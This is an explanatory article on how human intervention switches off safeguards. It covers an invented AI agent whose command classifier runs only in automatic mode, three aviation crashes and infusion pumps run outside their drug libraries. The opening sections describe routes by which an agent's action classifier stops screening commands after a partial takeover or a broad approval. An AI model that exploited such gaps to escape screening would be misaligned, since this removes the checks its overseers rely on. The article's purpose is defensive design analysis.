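# When human intervention switches off an AI system's safeguards

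## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on who is in control?

A safeguard is any function that prevents, blocks or warns of a harmful action or state. Many automated systems have safeguards that stop working when a person takes control. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running commands or using websites, towards a goal the user has set) to clean up a company's file server. A separate model, an action classifier, reviews each command the agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. When the agent gets a folder name wrong, the user switches to manual mode, types the right command, and lets the agent carry on with the remaining forty commands without switching back to automatic. The software runs the classifier only in automatic mode, so nothing screens those forty commands.

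The user was not careless, since they meant to correct only one command and no notice on the screen showed that doing so also turned off the check on all the others.

A mode is a state in which a system responds differently to the same input or situation than it does in its other states. The agent above has two modes. A classifier checks commands in one, but nothing checks the same commands in the other. The classifier is therefore a mode-dependent safeguard, which is active in some modes and inactive in others. A mode-independent safeguard stays active whoever or whatever is in control. For example, the fuse in a kettle's plug blows at the same current whether a person or a timer switched the kettle on.

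It is often harmless for a safeguard to depend on who is in control. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, lets users turn a system's AI component on or off at any time. The pattern also allows for a built-in guard that lets the component run only under conditions the designers set in advance, such as its domain of use or the limits of its competence. If the user switches off the whole component, its guard is no longer needed. Problems start when the user can switch off only part of the component. One of CSIRO's examples is Tesla's Autopilot, a set of driver assistance features that the driver can turn on or off while the car is moving.

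### In control of what?

A handoff passes control from the machine to a person, and a hand-back returns it to the machine. In a partial takeover, the person takes over some functions and the machine keeps the rest. Mixed control is any period when a person and a machine both act on the same task. The file server was under mixed control from the moment the user stepped in.

Partial takeover is an ordinary feature of agents. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems and distinguished two ways for a user to step in: interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, and takeover. In some systems, such as OpenAI's browser agent Operator, the user takes over the whole environment in which the agent is working. In others, such as the research system Cocoa, the user can take over single steps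 of the agent's workflow, as the invented user did.

The standard terms for dividing a task between person and machine come from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978. Under traded control, the person and the computer work on the same task at different times, while under shared control they work on it at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) shows how easily one machine can end up with both kinds of control. In a car whose steering wheel applies guiding forces that the driver can feel and push against, the driver and the computer share the steering, while the driver alone handles the speed. If the driver turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, steering is still shared but speed is traded. If a gas pedal that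 pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, the driver and the computer share both steering and speed.

In a car like that, "who is in control?" has separate answers for the steering and the speed, so a safeguard that depends on a single manual-or-automatic switch will sometimes use the wrong answer for at least one of them.

De Winter and colleagues argue that even specialists use "shared control" too loosely. In their strict sense, control is shared only when both parties work together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, do alone. A warning chime does not qualify, because the person still has to decide and act. The computer that keeps an aerodynamically unstable military aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that job by hand. By this standard, the user and the agent on the file server traded control of one step rather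 than sharing it. The looser term "mixed control" is useful here because it covers both shared and traded control, and a safeguard can be lost in either.

Control can also change without a person initiating it. De Winter and colleagues list several triggers besides a button press. An automated car may change mode because of its location, or return control to the driver because its sensors indicate that the driver is distracted. Emergency braking instead takes control from the driver. The more of these automatic changes a system has, the harder it is to tell which mode it is in.

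### Mode error

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) is the classic account of what happens when people lose track of which mode a system is in. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, in which people did something they did not intend. In his scheme, a mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode.

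The name comes from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. This was an early case of a slip that disabled the protection against slips. The person had typed the word correctly but was mistaken about which mode the system was in.

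Most people now know mode error from video calls. Someone mutes the microphone, answers the door, then comes back and talks to colleagues who cannot hear them. The Raskin Center's *Modes Are Still Harmful* uses this example and notes that people are especially likely to lose track of the mute state after such a distraction.

Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, named four features of a design that affect how likely the error is: how similar the modes are, how explicitly the system marks them, how well the marking prompts the right response, and how similar the required responses are across modes. The file-server agent does badly on all four. Its two modes look alike, the screen gives no sign that the classifier has stopped, and the user types the same sorts of commands in both.

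The same report has a less famous finding that may matter more for safeguards. Norman's group watched people use an office copier and found that they checked its settings mainly when they wanted something unusual. Otherwise they assumed the machine was in its default state, and often it was not. Norman called this a default error. People tend to assume a safeguard is on, because on most days it is on and nothing triggers it. Others on a call soon tell a speaker who is muted by mistake, but a user whose classifier is off may not find out until a command it would have blocked goes through.

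Norman turned these observations into advice for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), which defines slips as cases in which the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, the paper's answer to mode errors was better feedback, with the state of the system clearly and unambiguously available to the user. The summary also lists the rule that people will make errors anyway, so designers should make systems insensitive to them. Feedback helps by correcting the person's belief about the mode, whereas a safeguard that works in every mode helps even when that belief is wrong.

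Mode error and the loss of a safeguard often happen together, but either can happen without the other. In some cases the mode error causes the harm, as when the crew of Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, believed that the automation was controlling their speed when it was not. In others the person makes no error. The file-server user could know that the session was in manual mode and that manual mode has no classifier, and the agent could still delete the wrong directory at step thirty while the user was reading the output of step twelve. Telling people about the mode helps only if they can then do something about every action the machine takes in it.

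### Three ways an intervention removes a safeguard

Designers sometimes intend the person who takes over to replace the safeguard. They assume that someone who takes over a step is watching it, so an automatic check would only get in the way. This is reasonable when the person takes over everything. In a partial takeover, the designer is guessing where the person is looking, and the person will probably be watching the step that needed fixing rather than the others.

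Feng and colleagues describe a feature of some agents that also relies on a person to watch what the machine does. In "watch mode", an agent working on a sensitive page, such as a bank's website or an email account, requires the user's direct supervision. Operator also stopped taking its regular screenshots on these pages, which kept private information from being captured. Watch mode differs from the case here because the agent starts it and the user does not take over any step. Feng and colleagues warn that requiring users to watch does not guarantee meaningful attention, because they may grow complacent or let their attention wander.

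A safeguard can also disappear unintentionally when engineers build it into the automatic controller, so that it stops when the controller does. In the file-server software, the routine that runs commands automatically might call the classifier just before each one, while the separate routine for manual mode does not. This gap is undocumented because nobody decided to leave manual mode unprotected. If the agent's later commands also go through the manual routine, the classifier won't screen them.

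In an unstable military aircraft, by contrast, the stabilising computer works in an inner loop between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so it keeps working while the pilot flies by hand. Engineers had to keep it on because the aircraft could not fly without it, but the same placement would also work for a safeguard. A check placed between every source of commands and the thing they act on applies regardless of who sent the command, whereas one built into a single source covers only that source.

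Lastly, a safeguard can depend on who is in control because the software defers to the person's authority. Many agents show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. The software may treat approval as permission to skip the other checks, and it may treat a command that the user types, or a switch to manual, as approval given in advance. CSIRO's pattern lets a human expert approve or override the AI component's decisions in critical situations. An override is a human action that prevails over what the machine is doing or over a limit it enforces, and a reasonable argument for skipping the checks is that an override is of little use if other software can veto it.

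The weakness is that approving an action is different from screening it. A user who allows the agent to empty a temporary folder has confirmed that they want it emptied, but may not know that the folder is really a link to the live customer database. A classifier might catch the link when the user would miss it. Approval also tends to extend beyond the original command. It can cover all commands of that type, or everything until the session ends, and the permission modes of today's coding agents, which set what an agent may do without asking, differ partly in how much one approval covers. Feng and colleagues favour letting users write their own rules for when an agent must ask, but they add that systems will need to detect and remove malicious rules, such as ones that disable built-in safeguards. On that view, a user's approval should not be enough to switch off some protections.

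All three routes turn the classifier off in manual mode, so they look identical from the outside, but each needs a different repair. Moving the classifier out of the automatic controller fixes very little if the permission logic still lets approved commands skip it. Neither that change nor a fix to the permission logic will last if the product's designers believe that a person at the keyboard makes the classifier redundant.

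### Failures that look similar

Deliberately disabling a safeguard is a different problem from the file-server case, in which the user did not set out to turn anything off. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators turned off high-pressure emergency pumps that had started automatically. Norman writes that their instructions for other situations had told them to do this to avoid damaging the equipment. They misread the state of the reactor, but they knew which protection they were turning off.

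Another part of the same accident is much closer to the case of the lost classifier. When the main pumps that fed water to the plant's cooling system stopped, the auxiliary pumps started as they should, but no water got through because workers had shut two valves during servicing a few days earlier and had not reopened them. Norman calls this a side effect, an outcome that does no harm to the task at hand but may harm a later one. The report cites an estimate that people fail to reopen valves as often as one time in a hundred. The workers had to close the valves for the servicing, but nothing about the finished job prompted anyone to open them again. The lost classifier is a side effect in the same sense, because its absence did not spoil the step that the user came to fix.

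A machine that keeps running after a person tells it to stop is another kind of failure, because the intervention itself does not work. On the file server, the intervention worked exactly as the user wanted, and the harm came from its side effects. The engineering questions also differ. Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent halts cleanly, and whether it should abort at once, finish the current step or roll back what it has already done. An agent could pass every test of that kind and still resume work without its classifier.

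Finally, automation sometimes disables a protection that engineers designed for human operators. A self-driving computer might switch off the carmaker's own emergency braking whenever it is driving. The car then loses that protection when the computer takes over and regains it when the person does, the reverse of what happened on the file server. One car could have both faults, with one set of protections for the human driver, another for the computer, and neither fully active while they drive together.

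## How did pilots lose automatic protection by taking partial control?

Airliners carry flight recorders, so when a pilot's intervention removes a protection and the aircraft crashes, investigators can often time the loss of protection to within a few seconds. The main cases are Asiana 214 in 2013, Aeroflot 593 in 1994 and AirAsia 8501 in 2014. In each, someone in the cockpit interfered with part of the automation and unintentionally lost a protection. That loss explains some of the crashes more fully than others.

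### Asiana 214: the approach to San Francisco

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, reached San Francisco on the clear morning of 6 July 2013. The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were airline flying in the 777. The experienced 777 captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The trainee had never done this outside a simulator and felt stressed about it, according to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash.

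*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts the approach from the board's report. The plane was too high almost from the start. At the last checkpoint, 5.4 nautical miles from the runway, it was at 2,250 ft, 450 ft above the published minimum. The trainee set the autopilot's altitude selector to 3,000 ft, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing.

To get down faster, he then selected another autopilot mode, flight level change. In this mode the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the selected speed, while the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to make the plane climb or descend to the selected altitude. The plane was at about 1,600 ft, according to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*, and the selected altitude was 3,000 ft, so the nose came up and the levers moved forward. The trainee had apparently forgotten the setting he had made less than a minute earlier,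 the NTSB's Bramble said in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers against the autothrottle switched it to HOLD mode, in which it stays engaged but its motors no longer move the levers from where the pilot leaves them. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

In this partial takeover, the trainee meant to fly the descent by hand and expected the autothrottle to resume managing the speed once he had stopped the climb, but it never did. Cox, the NTSB investigator responsible for the operational side of the case, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the levers were at idle for one minute and ten seconds. The table combines his figures with those of Lacagnina, the NTSB slides and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER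 HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*.

| Height | Airspeed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Thrust levers at idle |
| 1,300 ft | 165 knots | Instructor says "speed"; trainee selects 137 knots, the approach speed |
| 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed correct but falling; engines at 24 percent, where a normal approach needs about 56 |
| 219 ft | about 130 knots | Lights beside the runway show the plane far below the proper path |
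| about 90 ft | 110 knots | Instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 39 ft | 103 knots | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |
| Seawall | 106 knots | Landing gear and rear fuselage strike |

At 500 ft the plane was briefly at the right speed and almost on the right path, but it was still losing speed and sinking below the path. A few seconds later the instructor said "It's low." He may have meant the speed or the height. The trainee, who still believed the autothrottle was holding the speed, apparently took it to mean height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane further. The cockpit's low-speed warning came at 120 knots. By the time the instructor added thrust, the plane could no longer climb away.

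The tail broke off on the seawall, and the rest of the plane slid, spun and caught fire. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries.

### Why the autothrottle did not wake up

The 777 protects against this loss of speed with a feature pilots call autothrottle wake-up. In most modes, if the autothrottle is disengaged but still armed and the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and restores the selected speed. Cox gives the threshold for this landing's flap setting as 8 knots below the reference landing speed. The reference speed was 132 knots, so in those modes wake-up would have come at 124 knots.

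Wake-up could not work on Flight 214 for two reasons. It engages an autothrottle that is off, but an autothrottle in HOLD already counts as engaged, even though its motors are inactive. Wake-up is also unavailable in flight level change, which was still the active mode after the trainee disconnected the autopilot. To keep the protection, he would have had to disconnect the autothrottle completely, leave it armed, and also switch out of flight level change, for example by returning to vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of descent and which he had used a little earlier.

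Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could briefly adjust the thrust by moving the levers, without first disconnecting the autothrottle. Cox explains that pilots of older Boeing models had to disconnect it.

The crew also came close to leaving HOLD by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows where to steer. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The crew of Flight 214 loosely followed this habit, but their two switches were never off at the same moment. The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that if both had been off together, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots. Boeing's manuals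 for 777 crews did not mention that the autothrottle behaves this way.

Of the two missed protections, the flight-director reset would probably have helped more. It would have kept the speed from falling below 137 knots, which happened at about 500 ft. Wake-up would not have activated until the speed reached 124 knots, when the plane was already below 219 ft with its engines near idle. Cox writes that wake-up would have brought the speed back to 137 knots, but jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle, so there would have been little margin.

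When the mode changed, the word HOLD appeared in green on a panel in front of each pilot. The board was not surprised that the pilots missed it, given research on how often pilots overlook unexpected mode changes on that panel. By the standard of Norman's advice on marking modes, the label was also a poor prompt for action. It described what would happen to the levers, and a pilot had to know the system's logic to work out that the low-speed protection was gone too.

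### What pilots and regulators knew beforehand

Few 777 pilots knew that logic. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception, according to Cox, and the training slides left it out. The simulator session that demonstrated wake-up did not include a case where it fails. One Asiana instructor had encountered the problem several times on real approaches and told his students about it, including the trainee on Flight 214. The instructor called it an "anomaly", but NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt objected that Boeing had designed the aircraft to work that way, FlightGlobal reported. The instructor's warning was never added to the airline's manuals or passed on to Boeing. After the crash, the trainee told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working".

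The trainee had heard about the trap at some point, which counts against the simplest explanation, that nobody told him. But one teacher had described it to him as an oddity, while the official material showed him a protection that worked.

Regulators had also encountered this problem on the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle works in much the same way. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was surprised during a 2010 flight when the plane slowed down without correcting itself. European regulators noted the same behaviour after their own flights on the 787 in 2011. They acknowledged that certification rules did not require wake-up, but said a pilot might well see its absence in certain modes as an inconsistency. They advised removing such exceptions, but Boeing kept this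 one.

### Fault, recommendations and a slow repair

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It also cited fatigue, the instructor's weak supervision and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as contributing factors. The NTSB found that this complexity, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, made mode error more likely.

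Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed and to abandon the landing in time. According to KQED, it argued that the pilots had reasonably trusted the autothrottle and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD. AIN (2014) reports that the airline also complained, in its submission to the board, that nothing adequately alerted the crew when the autothrottle stopped maintaining airspeed, and that the separate low-speed alert left too little time to recover during a landing.

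Boeing argued that the pilot should remain in charge. John Cashman, a retired 777 test pilot for the company, told the NTSB's hearing that Boeing avoids design elements that override the pilot and tries to "let him be the decider", the Lincoln Daily News reported. That is a serious principle, but it does not explain this exception very well, because the wake-up function adds thrust on its own in other modes while a pilot flies by hand. Boeing accepted that help in general but withheld it in modes that pilots could enter without realising.

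The board issued 27 recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) lists the 15 addressed to the FAA, which include better 777 training, a revised demonstration showing when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed, and a special review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed. The board also wanted alerts that account for height, speed and the time engines need to respond, because the existing low-speed alert was designed for cruising flight. It recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often.

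Training seems to have done little to fix the problem. Four years after the crash, a former NTSB member riding in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777 asked the captain whether the autothrottle would come out of HOLD automatically with the levers at idle. The captain answered incorrectly, according to the Informa Markets retrospective. One captain's mistake is weak evidence, but the accident was famous among 777 pilots by then.

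Changing the software took even longer. In response to the San Francisco investigation, Boeing developed a first update for the 777 that addressed low-speed protection, but the FAA did not make it compulsory. The update also introduced a new fault. During a go-around, a climb away from an abandoned landing, a pilot pushed the levers forward and the autothrottle failed to disconnect, which left the plane too slow.

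A directive in the Federal Register (2024) finally required a corrected version on an estimated 353 US-registered 777s. It took effect in April 2024 and gave operators 36 months to comply. Boeing asked the FAA to delete its finding that the 777 fleet had insufficient low-speed protection, and the FAA refused. A second directive in the Federal Register (2024) covers the 787, where the FAA had waited more than three years because the first update had again introduced an autothrottle fault. In its proposal for that rule, the FAA warned that crews flying with older software may believe the aircraft's systems will keep it from flying too slowly when those systems offer no such protection.

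### Aeroflot 593: half an autopilot

Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia on 22 March 1994, killing all 75 people on board. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) found that the aircraft had no silent warning light, although a popular version of the story says that one came on and the crew missed it. MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593* also points out that this version is wrong.

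A relief captain had let his 15-year-old son sit in his seat. The boy asked to turn the control wheel, and his father agreed. The autopilot was on, and the father used its heading knob to turn the plane left and then back to the right, before returning it to navigation mode. He had done the same for his daughter a few minutes earlier without trouble, because nobody had put any significant force on the wheel.

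This time the boy and the co-pilot were both holding their control wheels slightly to the right while the autopilot tried to bring the plane out of a right turn. When the force reached 11 to 13 kg, a torque limiter released the clutch connecting the autopilot to the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Airbus had provided this override as a safety mechanism for use outside normal operations. The A310's manual listed the required force as 15 to 17 kg and warned pilots not to work against an engaged autopilot.

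Only the roll control disconnected, while the autopilot stayed electrically engaged and kept holding the altitude. No light or sound signaled the change, and the display still showed the mode the captain had selected earlier. The commission noted that a Russian airworthiness standard called for a signal noticeable enough for pilots to detect such a change in time. The co-pilot might have felt the clutch release through his wheel, but with two people holding the controls, he could have mistaken the change in force for something the boy was doing.

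Until then the autopilot had also limited the bank, to 15 degrees in navigation mode and never more than 30, but now nothing did. At first the bank grew by a degree per second or less, too slowly for anyone to feel. The boy noticed first, and about seven seconds after the clutch had finished releasing, he asked why the plane was turning. While the pilots discussed whether it had entered a holding pattern, the bank passed 45 degrees, the aircraft's operating limit, again without a conspicuous alarm.

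The part of the autopilot that was still working made the situation worse. A steeply banked aircraft needs more lift to stay at the same height, so the autopilot kept increasing the angle at which the wings met the air, until the plane began to shake on the edge of a stall. The commission listed this height-keeping among the causes of the accident. The co-pilot started to roll the plane back at a bank of 63 degrees, which was too late. The autopilot kept correcting for lost height until someone's force on the control column disengaged that channel too, about 45 seconds after the roll control had disengaged. This disengagement, unlike the first, sounded a warning. The plane stalled, spun and hit the ground about two and a half minutes after the clutch released.

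On the A310, the remaining automation continued a task that made sense only while the bank was under control, and it could not bring the bank back under control itself. Asiana 214 does not show this danger of mixed control, because the 777's idle autothrottle merely failed to help. Switching off the A310's whole autopilot, with a clear warning, would have been safer than switching off half of it.

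The commission recommended that Russian specialists and the aircraft's designers find a way to stop the autopilot from dropping aileron control without warning.

### AirAsia 8501: resetting a computer in flight

AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Karimata Strait off Indonesia on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. The trouble began with a cracked solder joint in the system that limits how far the rudder can move. The joint had caused 23 malfunctions in the year before the crash, according to DW, and it caused four more on the last flight.

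The pilots handled the first three warnings well, according to investigators at a press conference covered by The Jakarta Post (2015). The fourth came fourteen minutes after the first. The correct procedure was to reset the two flight augmentation computers, which manage rudder functions, one after the other with switches on the overhead panel. According to SKYbrary's summary of the Indonesian investigation, *A320, en-route Karimata Strait Indonesia, 2014*, the crew instead tripped and reset the computers' circuit breakers. Three days earlier, the captain had watched an engineer clear the same fault this way on the ground, where nobody was relying on the protections the computers supported.

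Neither computer returned to normal operation. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from what Airbus calls Normal Law to Alternate Law. Under Normal Law, the flight-control computers limit what a pilot's stick movements can do, so the pilot cannot easily stall the plane or roll it too far. Alternate Law removes most of those limits. The loss of power also let the rudder move two degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled to as much as 54 degrees, according to the contributing factors printed in The Jakarta Post (2015).

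According to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*, nine seconds passed before either pilot made a manual input. The pilots then seem to have misunderstood each other, and the plane climbed rapidly and entered a long stall from which they did not recover.

The evidence that someone pulled the breakers is indirect. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes recorder data from a breaker reset on the ground on 25 December, and the data from the accident flight show a similar pattern. At the press conference, the investigators said they had no proof and confirmed that the captain would have had to leave his seat to reach the breaker (Business Insurance, 2015). The computers' loss of electrical power is much better established than who caused it or how.

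This case fits the idea of partial takeover less well than the other two, because the crew were trying to clear a fault and did not intend to take over any of the flying. But an intervention aimed at one function again removed protections from others. It also left the pilots flying by hand, with little warning, just when the limits on their inputs had gone.

### How the three compare

| | Asiana 214 | Aeroflot 593 | AirAsia 8501 |
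|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Pulled the thrust levers to idle against the autothrottle | Held the control wheels against the autopilot | Cut power to two computers, probably at the circuit breakers |
| What protection lapsed | Automatic speed control and low-speed wake-up | Automatic roll control and its bank limits | Autopilot, automatic thrust and most limits on pilot inputs |
| What the machine kept doing | Stayed engaged without moving the levers | Held altitude by raising the nose | Turned stick movements into control movements, with fewer limits |
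| What the display showed | HOLD, in green | The mode selected earlier, as if nothing had changed | Repeated cautions about the computers |

A better display would have helped the Aeroflot crew most. They had seconds in which a small correction would have been enough, and their instruments gave them the wrong information. On Asiana 214 the information was accurate, but most 777 pilots lacked the knowledge needed to understand it. For the AirAsia flight, AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports six master cautions before the autopilot disconnected, the last two triggered by the pilots' own actions. More alerts would have been little use to that crew, and the investigators asked Airbus for a better way of managing multiple and repeated ones.

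### Where pilot error explains more than design

Cox makes a strong case against the Asiana crew. The weather was clear and the crew could see the whole runway. After the speed fell below 137 knots, nobody moved the thrust levers for 28 seconds. Asiana's rules called for abandoning the landing at 500 ft because the plane was descending too fast with too little thrust. Adding normal thrust then would have led to a safe landing, whatever mode the autothrottle was in.

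The FAA test pilot's experience in 2010 supports Cox. That pilot misunderstood the autothrottle in the same way but noticed that the aircraft was slowing down. Misunderstanding HOLD was therefore not enough to cause a crash without poor monitoring as well.

The crew's flying and the design are hard to separate, however. People watch a quantity less closely when they think a machine is controlling it, and Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The decision to continue was not unusual either, since crews carry on to landing in about 97 percent of unstable approaches. It still seems right to me that the board ranked the crew's flying as the main cause and the design as a contributor. That order matters less for prevention, because Boeing could change the software on every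 777, while an airline cannot guarantee that its pilots are never tired.

The commission's list of causes for the Aeroflot 593 crash begins with the captain's decision to put his son at the controls, without which there would have been no force on the boy's wheel. The crew also made mistakes after the roll began. The commission calculated that the co-pilot could have stopped the roll if he had reacted just as quickly but at a bank of 40 degrees or less. Later, as the spin slowed, the plane would probably have become controllable again if the pilots had stopped pulling the control column back. But they had no training in recovering from such attitudes, and a hidden disconnection had put them there. Pilot error led to someone pushing against the autopilot, but the design allowed a push of that size to go unnoticed until the plane was in a steep bank.

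The people involved bear the most responsibility in the case of AirAsia 8501. If the investigators' reading of the recorder is right, the crew replaced a written procedure with one the captain had seen on the ground, and knew they were interrupting a flight computer. The aircraft warned them of the resulting faults. It was still flyable in Alternate Law, but the pilots' inputs stalled it. Normal Law would have limited those inputs. The airline's maintenance was also to blame, since it had let the same fault recur for a year. Nurcahyo Utomo, one of the investigators, asked the airline and Airbus for procedures that would keep pilots from improvising, because the next crew might try something other than a circuit breaker.

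## How do medical devices lose their limits when staff work by hand?

Hospitals give many drugs through infusion pumps, which push fluid from a bag or syringe into a patient's vein at a set rate. A smart infusion pump also has dose error reduction software (DERS), which checks the dose against a drug library. For each drug in the library, the hospital enters standard concentrations and the lowest and highest acceptable doses. These limits can differ between wards, since an ordinary adult dose could kill a newborn.

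The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes two kinds of limit in *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021). At a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose and continue. At a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse either enters a dose within the limits or programs the drug as a basic infusion, outside the drug library.

In basic mode, the nurse types in a rate and a total volume, and the pump delivers them. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) defines this mode as one that bypasses all the pump's safety features except the volume to be infused. Control is then mixed, because the nurse has taken over choosing the rate while the machine goes on delivering the drug for hours. A nurse who uses basic mode usually knows that the protection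 is off, unlike the pilots of Asiana 214.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the protection matters. A doctor orders morphine at 2 mg an hour. The syringe holds 50 mL at 1 mg per mL, so the right rate is 2 mL an hour. The hospital has set a soft limit of 5 mg an hour and a hard limit of 10 mg an hour. The nurse means to type 2.0 but misses the decimal point and enters 20.

In library mode the pump has the drug's name and concentration, so it converts the entry to 20 mg an hour, twice the hard limit, and does not start. In basic mode it has only a rate and a volume. A rate of 20 mL an hour is ordinary for a bag of salt water, and the infusion starts without an alert. After half an hour the patient has received 10 mg, the amount ordered for five hours. The volume setting stops the pump only when the syringe is empty, after two and a half hours, by which time the patient has received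 50 mg.

The library would not catch every mistake. If the nurse had typed 4 instead of 2, the double dose would have stayed under the soft limit, and the pump would have delivered it in either mode.

### How often staff bypass the library

According to American Nurse, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that works to prevent medication errors, recommends that hospitals use the dose checks for at least 95 percent of intravenous medications. Most hospitals meet that target in the newest published data. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that staff had programmed 96.1 percent of them through the drug library. The other 542,051 infusions were run in basic mode, and the lowest rate of library use in the data was 73 percent.

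These figures are probably better than those for hospitals in general. The institutions had enrolled in a programme for analysing their pumps' performance, and they all used the same pump platform. The infusions date from 2014 to 2020, and the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Library use is lower elsewhere. In the newborn intensive care unit that Melton and colleagues studied, staff started 13 percent of infusions in basic mode. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (2026) puts library use at roughly 65 to 80 percent in the first year after a hospital introduces the pumps.

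A hospital can also meet the target without getting much from its dose checks. Staff in the Baxter data overrode 96.4 percent of the alerts they could override, and hospitals above the 95 percent line did not differ significantly from those below it. The researchers also counted "good catches", alerts after which staff changed the programming, and found about one for every 34.5 library infusions. But they counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even if the nurse then left the library and ran the same dose in basic mode.

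### What harm follows

The Joint Commission reports that bypassing a smart pump or its drug library makes up about 10 percent of all errors or policy violations in giving infusions. The figure comes from *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock, Dykes and colleagues, 2016), a study in which observers in ten US hospitals checked 1,164 medication administrations and found at least one error in 60 percent of them. Labelling problems were the most common type, according to *Making Healthcare Safer III*, a US government evidence review (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020). The 10 percent is therefore a share of a total that includes many labelling problems, and it does not measure how often nurses skip the library.

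Excluding breaches of hospital policy, the observers rated 492 errors as having reached the patient without causing harm. Another four required extra monitoring or a check that the patient was unharmed, and one may have caused temporary harm.

The same group later tested a safety programme, but it barely changed how often staff bypassed the protection. Staff failed to use the pump or library in 11.7 percent of observations before the programme and 11.4 percent after, according to the scoping review *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* (2023). Observers judged that nearly all of these lapses reached the patient without causing harm, and rated none as more serious.

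Studies of this size can easily miss a rare, severe overdose. The newborn unit's pump records, which cover about 370,000 infusion starts over three years, show better what the limits stop. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the highest permitted dose. The drugs included fentanyl, insulin and morphine. The researchers reviewed 20 of the blocked attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies.

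That is about one blocked attempt for every 2,000 starts in library mode. If nurses made such errors equally often in basic mode, about 24 would have gone through unchecked in the three years. This estimate is rough and may well be too high, because staff ran many plain fluids in basic mode and only 60 percent of the library's entries had a hard maximum. It could also be too low if nurses switched to basic mode after a hard limit stopped them. Melton and colleagues acknowledge that staff may restart a cancelled infusion in basic mode, where it produces no more alerts.

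### Why nurses work around it

Often the library lacks what the nurse needs. Melton and colleagues asked staff in the newborn unit about basic mode and learned that the library offered few intravenous fluids compared with the variety in use. A nurse with a bag that was not on the list could not run it with the library's limits in place. Drug shortages can have the same effect, because a substitute may come in a concentration that nobody has entered in the library.

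Sometimes the limit blocks a reasonable action. In the other five of the 20 blocked attempts, nurses in the same unit deliberately programmed two to four times the dose to fill new tubing with the drug in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. They had urgent patients to treat, and the pump could not detect whether the drug was filling new tubing or going into a baby.

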